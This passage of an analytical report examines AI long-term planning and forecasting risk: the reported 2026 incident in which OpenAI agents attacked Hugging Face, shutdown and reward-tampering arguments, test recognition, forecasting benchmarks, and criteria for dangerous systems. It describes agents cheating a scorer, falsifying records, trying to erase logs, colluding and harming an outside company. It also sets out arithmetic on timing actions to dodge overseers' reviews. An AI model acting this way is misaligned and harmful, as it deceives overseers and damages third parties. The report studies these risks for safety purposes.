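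METR found that, within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any exercise without solving it. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, and the agents could have submitted the answers they already had. Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had said that the agents were after the solutions to the exercises.

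Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had exercises that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. OpenAI found that agents behaved worst when they had an exercise that might be impossible and a lot of time and computing power to spend on it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the hardest 22%.

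The agents were trying to get a passing score on an exercise within days, and METR's account gives no reason to think that most of them were working towards anything beyond that. The breach is therefore poor evidence that current models pursue distant goals. But the agents set intermediate goals, divided up the work and changed course when an approach failed, which is much better evidence that current models can carry out plans with many dependent steps.

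The evidence for coordination is the clearest. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often delegated parts of the work to others. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others, which would be unexpected if they were only trying to maximise their own scores. Their written reasoning suggests a general inclination to help other agents.

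So the breach was a short-term attempt to get a score, using plans that had many steps and depended on coordination. It also shows a case that the switch example leaves out, since the agent with a short horizon in that example had no reason to interfere. An agent given an impossible exercise expects to gain nothing from honest work, so it has little to lose by trying something else, even if its horizon is short.

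METR's review has limits. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, in practice 7 to 13 July, and METR could not run the main model itself. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read much of them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Still, The Decoder reports that Anthropic disclosed incidents similar to this breach and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

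### Whether language models pursue a distant goal

A language model first learns to imitate human text, and that training doesn't give it a single goal that overrides everything else. Cohen largely accepts this. In his 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, he called current chatbots an "unholy hybrid" because they were technically reinforcement learners, but not very strong ones, since most of their ability came from imitation. He thinks a pure imitator would be fairly safe however capable it became. A system that imitates a person writing an essay may do extraordinary calculations internally, but its essay will be about as effective as one the person would write.

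Developers now rely less on imitation. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques used after a model's initial training, including refining it for specific tasks. Cohen thought it plausible that retraining an imitator towards another objective would release abilities that imitation had kept hidden. According to Forlini, OpenAI found that unintended communication among its agents "rose sharply over the course of training".

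A system can also learn the wrong goal from training that looks successful. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent was still competent, but it had learned to reach a location rather than to collect a coin.

*The Hot Mess of AI* raises a different doubt, about whether models that fail on long tasks are pursuing any goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias and variance:

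$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is consistent error, like that of a clock that is always ten minutes slow, and variance is inconsistent error. The paper found that models' errors became less consistent as sequences of reasoning and actions grew longer, and that smarter models were not reliably more coherent. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would make biased errors, so the paper concludes that advanced systems are more likely to fail by accident than by pursuing a stable goal.

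This is good evidence about what usually happens when a single model fails, but it is less reassuring about many agents working together. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and only a small minority had to work towards the same goal for the breach to happen. Individual runs crashed or ended, but their messages remained, so later agents could continue the work. A group can evidently pursue a goal for longer than its members can. However, this group was pursuing a score, and it remains unproven that current models pursue distant goals.

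### Whether power helps with most goals

Money and electricity are useful for many different goals, from curing malaria to making paperclips. Philosophers call such things convergent instrumental goals. In the best-known formal work on them, Turner and colleagues prove theorems about the tendency of optimal plans to keep options open. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), they then suggest, without much argument, that optimal plans also tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

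The argument ends in catastrophe only if the system finds it worthwhile to take enough power to disempower humanity permanently. That is a big step beyond keeping its options open, since it could keep plenty of them open with far less power.

Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the idea predicts much (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). Often nobody can tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a fishing boat may be worth more than its price in cash to someone on a remote island, but less to someone in a desert. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

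That exception helps Cohen and colleagues' argument, because their proposal covers only sufficiently capable systems. But it also makes the premise weaker for current models than for ones nobody has built yet, so an assessor can't use it to rate a current model's planning ability.

Cohen's own earlier argument relies less on power in general. As he explained to the Center for AI Policy, it concerns an agent that:

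- forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do
- gathers information whenever it is worth the cost
- does not rule out in advance that it could get a high reward by tampering with whatever delivers the reward
- can experiment with such tampering fairly cheaply.

If the agent also has some way to take over the infrastructure around it, Cohen expects it to do so and then set its reward to the maximum. Its main incentive would then be to stop anyone from interrupting that reward. The chance of an interruption never falls to zero, so more energy and defences would always be of some use.

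The third assumption matters most. Cohen says it is much less plausible for people than for reinforcement learners. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they chose, and he concedes that no one understands the brain well enough to explain why. If training could give an AI system a similar reluctance, this version of the argument would fail.

### What a planner would need to foresee and do

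A system would need other abilities besides understanding that people might interfere. Bengio and colleagues list seven that are relevant to loss of control. The last column of the table below shows METR's findings on the July breach alongside them.

| Capability | Meaning | In the July breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic capabilities | Making and carrying out plans, delegating and using tools despite obstacles | Agents kept up a joint campaign for days |
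| Deception | Systematically giving others false beliefs | About 7% of transcripts contained falsified records, all in small tests |
| Theory of mind | Inferring what people believe and want | Agents tried to predict an automated scorer, and got it wrong |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself or its setting, such as being in a test | Agents knew that something would score them |
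| Oversight evasion | Getting round or disabling monitoring | Agents looked for ways to alter or erase the record of their actions |
| Persuasion | Convincing others to do or believe something | Some agents pressed others to sacrifice their own exercises |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Making or maintaining copies or variants of itself | Not among METR's main findings |

Bengio and colleagues say that experts don't agree on which combination of these abilities would be enough for loss of control, or at what level. An assessor therefore can't judge how dangerous a model is by counting how many of the abilities it has. Most of the entries in the last column are also crude forms of the capability. Tricking a scoring program, for example, takes much less skill than misleading a team of investigators.

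In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought that AI agents could not yet operate on their own long enough for a loss of control, because they lost track of their progress and often failed to adapt to obstacles. That assessment looks a little dated after July, at least for agents in groups. But they also wrote that a system would have to combine several of these abilities over a long period in the real world, and a few days inside one company's test is well short of that.

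A model can be dangerous even if it is a poor judge of what its overseers will do, because it only has to expect interference to act against it. A wrong expectation can do more damage than a correct one. The July agents spent days trying to get past a check that apparently did not exist, and this mistake was the reason they attacked Hugging Face.

### What institutions can stop

Other considerations can outweigh a model's reason to prevent interference. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that staying in operation may help with many goals, but argues that showing systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophic way requires much stronger premises. The system must have more to gain than to lose by resisting, and the resistance must have a fair chance of working.

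The switch example can include that chance. Suppose an attempt to disable the switch succeeds with probability $s$, and that operators who catch the agent shut it down at once, leaving it with nothing. For an agent that looks a year ahead, the attempt is worthwhile only if $360s$ is more than 96, so $s$ must be above about 27%. Good security and watchful staff could keep it below that. For an agent that looks ten years ahead, the threshold is under 3%. Institutions can deter a planner, but the further ahead it looks, the lower they have to keep its chance of success.

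In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence matters less than power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that society hands over power slowly where mistakes do serious harm. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make organisations cautious, and regulators such as those that approve medical devices add to the delay. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a model with a brilliant plan would still face restricted access, approval procedures and people who refuse its requests.

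The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals arranging it. It also thinks the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and the military, and that AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI.

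The July breach partly supports both sides. OpenAI, the institution closest to the agents, did not stop them because it did not learn of their attack on Hugging Face until about a week later, Forlini reports. Hugging Face limited what the plan achieved by cutting the agents off on 13 July, when METR found they still had no general way of fooling the scorer, but the plan had already harmed an outside company.

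Bengio and colleagues say the damage a system could do depends partly on three features of its setting: what it can reach, what it has permission to do, and how critical the systems it works with are. These are all affordances, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where operators actually restrict them. It is much less reassuring about a company that lets its most capable models run thousands of experiments at once.

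### Whether tests can settle the matter

Testing whether an agent would escape human control presents a dilemma. If the test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape, it might succeed. If the opportunity is fake, a capable agent might notice and behave well until its developers release it. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that tests with fake opportunities work, and that those papers would be irrelevant to the first agents able to recognize the opportunities as fake.

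Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) say in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced models can often recognise tests, and that this makes results unreliable if the models then behave differently. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions.

However, recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) treats recognition and behaviour as separate questions. It cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were in a test. It also cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues on the "compliance gap", roughly the difference in how often a model complies with requests when it thinks it is being observed and when it thinks it isn't. Only five of the 25 models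 they tested had a gap of more than 1%.

The July agents also misbehaved in a test, even though they knew they would be scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They made little effort to hide their behavior in the test, and developers learned a great deal from it. Tests can therefore be useful, but this result doesn't refute the claim by Cohen and colleagues, which is about far more capable planners.

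A pass is stronger evidence of safety when the model was less likely to recognise the test. If an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would misuse a real opportunity, and assumes that a safe model always passes while a dangerous one passes only if it recognises the test, then the effect of a pass can be calculated. It lowers the assessor's estimate to about 18% if a dangerous model would recognise the test 90% of the time, and to about 2% if it would do so 10% of the time. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark partly to measure how detectable individual tests are, which could help an assessor judge which of these cases is closer. The benchmark can't rule out a future model that recognises every test, so a failure will remain more informative than a pass.

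### The proposal not to build such systems

Besides the ban, Cohen and colleagues want mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build such systems. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that some possible long-term planning agents would be "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build those and avoid the harmful ones. He would relax the rules once researchers learned how.

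Cohen would decide which systems are capable enough by listing capabilities that suggest an agent could escape control, then estimating the computing power and kind of training needed to produce such an agent. Systems below that level would be exempt, as would systems that only imitate human behaviour. He acknowledged that this would be rough. When asked for a limit on training computation, he first suggested 10 to the power of 20-something operations, then changed the exponent to 30-something. He also accepted that a ban would cover some harmless systems, because he doesn't think anyone can separate them precisely from dangerous ones soon enough.

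If the premises hold, the case for a ban is strong, since a mistake could be irreversible and a test would give no warning. But the premises are much more plausible for a hypothetical planner that outclasses people than for any model now in use. The proposal depends on identifying when a model becomes such a planner, and nobody has a good way to do that yet.

Cohen would stop developers from building highly capable systems "explicitly designed to be maximally competent at pursuing long-term goals". It is far from clear that such a ban would have covered OpenAI's agents in the July breach, because they were trying to pass an exercise within days.

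## Forecasting, and when it adds to danger

The ban that Cohen and colleagues propose would not cover a system that only answers questions about the future, because its users choose all the actions. How much danger remains depends on the kind of forecasting, and language models have recently become good at a kind that older software could not do.

### Three kinds of forecasting

The most familiar kind of forecasting extends a series of data. A supermarket uses years of daily milk sales to predict tomorrow's, a grid operator predicts tomorrow's electricity demand, and a weather service predicts tomorrow's temperature. The software learns from thousands of similar days, and each day's result shows how accurate the last forecast was. This kind of forecasting has natural limits. For example, weather forecasts become random about 15 days out because the atmosphere is chaotic, according to Hindustan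 Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Elections, wars and court rulings have no such series. The forecaster has to find roughly comparable past cases, decide how comparable they are, and adjust for the news. AI systems that do this usually consist of a general-purpose language model and a scaffold that takes it through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking one such system, from the company FutureSearch, how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The system started three subagents and read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five minutes it answered 7%.

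Conditional forecasting means predicting what would happen if somebody took a given action, such as cutting a police budget or making a vaccine compulsory. It is the most useful kind of forecasting for anyone deciding what to do, including someone planning an attack.

### Scoring a forecast

Most of the tests below use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Testers average the score over many questions.

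If the true chance of the event is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

Only the second term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when $p = q$, so a forecaster does best by giving an honest probability. The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. It is large for toss-ups and small for near-certainties, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable.

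Some tests convert the average Brier score into a Brier Index, $100(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

In a live tournament in 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than a forecaster who always predicts 50%, according to a summary of early research in *Foresight Arena* (2026). AI models have since nearly closed the gap with the best human forecasters.

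Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs the most careful comparison of AI and human forecasters. It gives AI systems ("bots") and ten human experts ("Pros") the same questions about future events, and it hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It then combines the ten Pros into one team and the best ten bots into another. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

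| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). In the spring, 173 bots forecast on 297 Metaculus questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. That sample is too small to show that the teams are equal, and the spring interval is compatible with a modest lead for the Pros or a smaller one for the bots. In the summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. But the change since 2025 is far too large to be luck, and it came early. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could pass the Pros by mid-2027, although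 it was projecting for single models with a standard prompt, not for teams of specialised bots.

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which includes superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts. Half of its questions come from records such as share prices ("dataset questions") and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms ("market questions"). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the startup Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above them on market questions. Luck could easily explain that difference (p = 0.41 in the institute's test), and the institute thinks the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

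The human forecasts in this comparison are old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's public data, counts 39 superforecasters, who forecast only once, on 21 July 2024. Their scores cover 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions, while some AI systems have answered thousands from later rounds. The institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas teams that discuss and revise do better. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasts, but the objection is fair.

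High scores on ForecastBench's market questions may also partly reflect copying. For each of these questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus calculated that repeating the price would score about 71 on the Brier Index. Of the 527 entries with enough data, 442 did significantly worse. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Only Cassi, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, came close to demonstrably beating the price, and neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 tests. The superforecasters saw the price too, so the chance to copy it doesn't favour either side, but it makes a high score on market questions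 much weaker evidence of independent judgement than it seems.

An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time on 5 September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and all the questions resolve within about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, likens recent tournament successes to exhibition results. That seems right, since the stricter comparison with the Pros in the same season ended in a near tie.

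### Leaked answers

Researchers who don't want to wait for events often test models on questions about the past. The answer may be in the model's training data, or on a web page it finds during research. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, gives this as a reason to doubt several claims of parity with superforecasters. In one of them, a model scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd, but an informal check on other questions failed to reproduce the result. Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't solve the problem. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid it by asking only about the future.

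In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tried to keep later information out of a forecasting test on past events. They posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, after the main training data of every tested model ended. The models could search 20 million news pages captured before that date, as well as the live web. A second model, which saw neither the question nor the answer, screened each live web page for later information and withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. When Wang and colleagues had it review 3,087 pages again more thoroughly, it found 14 that it had wrongly let through. Some leaks probably remain, but not many.

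On the 54 questions that also had a price on Polymarket, a prediction market, the leading AI agents did about as well as the market. The test blocked known prediction-market sites, so this is better evidence of independent judgement than ForecastBench offers, though all 54 questions date from the same day. Even the best agent's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast. On roughly a quarter of the 287 questions, the agents did worse on average than that constant forecast.

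The best AI forecasters are probably about as good as expert humans on public questions that resolve within months. Nobody knows yet whether this holds for forecasts over several years, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough. Forecasting skill also doesn't carry over to every subject. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated progress in AI itself every year.

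### How a forecaster becomes a planner

Suppose a campaigner wants the council to close a street to cars, and asks a forecaster for the chance of success under three actions. The forecaster gives 0.3 for a petition, 0.5 for a lawsuit, and 0.7 for a deal with the local shopkeepers. The forecaster has only answered three questions, but the campaigner can turn the answers into a plan by choosing the action with the highest chance. A one-line program could make that choice, because the forecaster has already done the hard part of planning, which is predicting the consequences.

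Longer plans work in the same way. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, with ten options at each. At each step, the user can ask how likely each option is to lead to the goal, assuming they choose sensibly afterwards. They take the best one and see what happens before asking again. This requires only 200 forecasts, rather than one for every possible sequence. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At $3 each, 200 AI forecasts would cost $600. From the human team, they would cost about $2 million and take nearly four years if the team worked on one at a time.

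Choosing the action with the highest forecast also magnifies errors. If 1,000 possible actions each have a true 50% chance of success, and a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest forecast will typically be about 82%, purely because of error. A planner who acts on that forecast will still succeed only half the time. A forecaster can therefore do well in a tournament and still be a poor basis for choosing among many options.

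Conditional forecasts can also mislead planners, even when correct, because planners need to know what an action would cause. Suppose someone asks whether the economy is more likely to be weak in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The right answer may be yes simply because a weak economy in 2026 would help them win, even if their victory wouldn't harm the economy. One remedy is to include other factors, such as the state of the economy in 2026, in the question. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team to work through but feasible for an AI.

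There is little evidence that AI systems can do this. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions. They are now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, where a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

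A driving benchmark produced similar results. *Thinking Ahead* (Gong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) showed models video from a car's front camera and asked about the seconds that followed. Some questions were hypothetical, such as what would most likely happen if the car turned left at a constant radius. GPT-5 averaged about 49 out of 100 across nine kinds of question but scored only 21 on the hypothetical ones. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and predicting collisions from video is very different from predicting a council's vote. Still, both results suggest that the tournament scores overstate how useful these systems would be to a planner.

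### Market and military advantage

A forecast is worth money when it is better than other people's. If a contract that pays $1 costs 60 cents, and the true chance of a payout is 70%, the buyer makes an average profit of 10 cents, or 17%. Once everyone has the same forecaster, the price rises to 70 cents and the profit disappears.

There is some evidence of this kind of advantage. FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi, another prediction market, grew by 6% from $100,000 between June and September, the Hindustan Times reports. One of the developers behind Preseen, a rival company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical user could earn. A founder of Preseen said hedge funds are the quickest buyers of AI forecasts, Hürriyet Daily News reports in *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

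None of this is severe harm. One trader's profit on a prediction market is mostly another's loss. Severe harm would require something like many funds selling at once because they all rely on the same model, or one company forecasting so much better than everyone else that it gained real economic power. Both scenarios are theoretical, and the second becomes less plausible as more companies sell similar forecasts for a few dollars.

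There is much less evidence on whether AI forecasting gives a military advantage. The same Preseen founder told Hürriyet Daily News that he was a little scared because Russia or China might have better systems, but he was expressing a worry rather than reporting a finding. Tournament results are a poor guide to military use because tournament questions are resolved from public sources. A general wants to know what an enemy will do next, when the relevant facts are secret and the enemy is trying to be unpredictable. Still, governments seem to find AI forecasts useful. Toby Shevlane, whose 2023 list of dangerous capabilities mentioned high scores in forecasting competitions, co-founded the forecasting company Mantic, which has worked for the British government.

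### Predicting how overseers will react

An AI agent that wanted to evade its overseers would benefit from knowing when they were checking its actions. Suppose that staff review one in ten of an agent's actions, and that a harmful scheme takes 20 actions. If the agent can't tell which actions they will review, the chance that they see at least one of the 20 is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. If it can predict the reviews well enough to take each of the 20 actions when the chance of review is only 1%, the figure drops to 18%, even though staff do the same amount of reviewing.

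The ability to predict what overseers will do clearly could make a model more dangerous, since it would weaken human oversight, the safeguard meant to contain every other capability. But the evidence that models have this ability is mixed. Many advanced models can recognise when they are being tested, which is a related skill, but the agents in the Hugging Face breach badly mispredicted their overseers. Forecasting tournaments don't settle the question, because they cover topics like central banks and elections, not what a particular engineer will check on a given day.

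Operators can also defend themselves easily by using a random number generator to choose which actions to review. This leaves no pattern to learn, so the chance stays at 88% however good the forecaster is. Human reviewers are much easier to predict when their tiredness follows a pattern, such as getting tired on Friday afternoons.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

When a navigation app predicts a traffic jam, drivers take another road and the jam may never form. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this effect its standard mathematical treatment, in which the data a model is used on depends on the model itself. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that results from using it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would score better when each is scored on the data that results from its own use.

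The difference matters, as a small example shows. Suppose people trust a forecaster so much that if it publishes a probability $p$ of a run on a certain bank, the actual chance becomes

$$q = 0.3 + 0.65p.$$

A forecast of zero leaves the chance of a run at 30%. The stable forecast, which equals the chance it produces ($p = q$), is about 86%. Its expected Brier score is $0.86 \times 0.14$, or about 0.12. But a forecast of 100% raises the chance of a run to 95% and has a better expected score, 0.05. A system that chose its forecasts purely to get the best score would therefore forecast a run with certainty and make one very likely.

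Perdomo and colleagues' evidence consists of theorems and a simulation in which loan applicants adapt to a credit-scoring model. They show that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the world reacts weakly enough to the predictions. Ordinary forecasts certainly influence events, but the claim that an AI system would learn to steer events to improve its score is still a theoretical argument, and it depends on how developers train the system. If they train it on past events, its forecasts cannot change the outcomes, so training does not reward steering. Training on live questions with published forecasts would reward steering only if enough people acted on the forecasts to change the result.

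A person could also exploit the effect by publishing a false forecast of a bank run under the name of a trusted AI system. This would depend on the system's reputation and require no forecasting skill.

### A predictor without goals

Some researchers see forecasting as the way to avoid dangerous AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, "Scientist AI", that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system would have no goals of its own in the world. It could help with research, and it could also serve as a safeguard for AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

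A system that doesn't prefer one future to another has no reason to keep itself running, which answers the argument that a capable planner would resist control. The proposal to build such a system is also more ambitious than a promise to train agents better, because it removes the preferences that could lead a system to resist.

A predictor's lack of goals doesn't protect against misuse, because anyone can supply one. A short program could list some actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve the goal, carry out the best one and repeat. The predictor would still have no goals, but together with the program it would form a planning agent, potentially a very good one.

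Using a predictor in such a loop still helps somewhat against loss of control, because the goal is a line of text that its owner can read and change, unlike a goal that a model picked up by accident in training. The risk also depends heavily on who writes the list of actions. If disabling the off switch would raise the chance of success, the predictor will correctly predict that, and the program will choose that action if it is on the list. A person would presumably leave it off. A language model instructed to suggest anything that might work could well include it, and the loop would then resist shutdown although neither the predictor nor the user intended it.

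A company that runs the predictor on its own computers could make such loops harder to build, for instance by limiting how many questions a customer can ask or refusing questions on some subjects. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and a sister model already declined some questions, mostly political ones. These measures restrict how people can use the model without reducing its capability, so they would stop working if someone published or stole the model.

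The guard needs accurate probabilities for rare disasters, but the usual tests barely measure that accuracy. If an action has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and the forecaster estimates 0.1%, the expected Brier score rises by $(0.01-0.001)^2$, or about 0.00008. A forecaster could be wrong by a factor of ten about every catastrophe with almost no effect on its leaderboard score. The guard would also need to be good at conditional forecasting, where AI systems have done worst so far.

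Today's AI forecasters are very different from Scientist AI. The ones that do well in tournaments are agents that search the web, start subagents and decide for themselves what to read next before giving a probability. Wang and colleagues let theirs make up to 100 tool calls per question.

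## Telling dangerous planning and forecasting from ordinary machine learning

A shop's ordering program forecasts and plans too, but it is about as dangerous as a calculator.

### A program that orders stock

Suppose a shop sells frozen cakes. Daily demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The shop loses $4 in profit on each sale it misses by running out, and pays $1 to store each cake left at the end of the day. Each night a program orders enough cakes to bring the stock up to some level for the next day.

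The forecast is the range of likely demand, which the program estimates from past sales. To choose the stock level, it considers adding one more cake. The extra cake gains $4 if demand turns out to be higher than the stock and loses $1 if it doesn't. The program should therefore keep adding cakes until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

$$4\,P(D>Q) = 1\times P(D\le Q), \quad\text{so}\quad P(D\le Q)=\frac{4}{4+1}=0.8,$$

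where $D$ is demand and $Q$ is the stock level. The best level is the 80th percentile of demand. In a normal distribution that lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the answer is $100 + 0.84\times 20$, or about 117 cakes.

Stocking 117 costs the shop about $28 a day on average in missed sales and storage, compared with $40 if it stocked the average demand of 100. Over ten years the program would save roughly $43,000. It would place about 3,650 orders in that time, and each would depend on the ones before because one night's leftovers reduce the next day's order.

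If the supplier needed six months' notice, the program would also have to forecast six months ahead, but that would not make it more dangerous.

### Marks of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, offer a more detailed test. They list four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

- underspecification: how far it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
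- directness of impact: how far it affects the world without a person in between
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its designers built it to achieve a measurable objective
- long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, pick the papers and write the summary, whereas a more agentic system can do all of this when given only the topic.

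All four are matters of degree, and the shop's program has some of each. Nobody tells it to stock 117 cakes, it minimises a cost, its orders depend on one another, and it acts directly if no manager checks them. Chan and colleagues count Amazon's use of reinforcement learning in its supply chain among the increasingly agentic systems that companies have deployed. A chess engine has more agency by this test, because its only instruction is to win and it plans many moves ahead.

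The four marks are a good guide to how much a system decides for itself. They weren't meant to single out severe harm, and they don't, because none of them concerns how many things a system can do or how bad the results could be. The fourth also groups planning with long-range prediction, as the EU Code's entry does, so a 40-year pension projection would meet it.

### Six criteria

The ordering program's limits suggest a better test. Suppose a criminal steals it to cause a blackout. The program can plan only stock, and its only action is to order some number of cakes. It can't predict how a guard or an engineer would react. A manager may have to approve its orders, and the criminal can't give it a different goal. At worst, the shop ends up with too many cakes. Each of these six obstacles gives a criterion, but none is enough by itself.

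Range is the number of unrelated kinds of task that a system can handle without its developers adapting it to each one. In a call for new tests of AI agents, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was particularly interested in whether agents could produce winning strategies in several fields without special preparation for any of them. But an assessor who looked only at range would flag a model that forecasts milk sales, river levels and hospital admissions, even though it only produces a series of numbers, and would miss a program that could only find and exploit weaknesses in the software that runs power stations.

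Operators can check a short, fixed list of actions in advance, but they can't check every message or program that a language model might write. Still, some open-ended systems are harmless. Chan and colleagues mention DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. A fixed set of actions can also be dangerous, since a system that could only launch missiles, wait or stand down could start a war.

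Whether a system models people and their responses is an imperfect criterion for dangerous planning. A system that does so can bluff people, persuade them or avoid their checks. But an assessor using this criterion would also have to flag Cicero, which combined a language model with planning and reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate, even though it only played a game. The assessor could miss a program that planned the production of a nerve agent in an automated laboratory, because that would take a lot of chemistry but no understanding of people. The criterion is also hard to apply. According to work that Chan and colleagues cite, recommendation systems that learn by trial and error over long periods have an incentive to change what their users want. Such a system could learn to do this without containing anything an inspector would recognise as a model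 of a person.

Whether a system can act without approval is easier to check, but it is a poor guide to danger. Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but don't have agency, because their actions affect only the product they are making. A model that writes plans for a terrorist can be dangerous even though it takes no action itself and the terrorist approves every step.

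How easily someone can turn a system to other goals matters most for misuse, but it doesn't settle whether the system is dangerous. The general-purpose solvers that schedule nurses' shifts and football matches will optimize for any goal a user can write as equations, and nobody worries about them. A program that could only spread through hospital networks and demand ransoms would be very dangerous despite having no other use. A model that anyone can redirect with a sentence is more useful to an attacker, but being easy to redirect can also reduce the risk of losing control, since a model is harder to control when its own operators can't change its goals.

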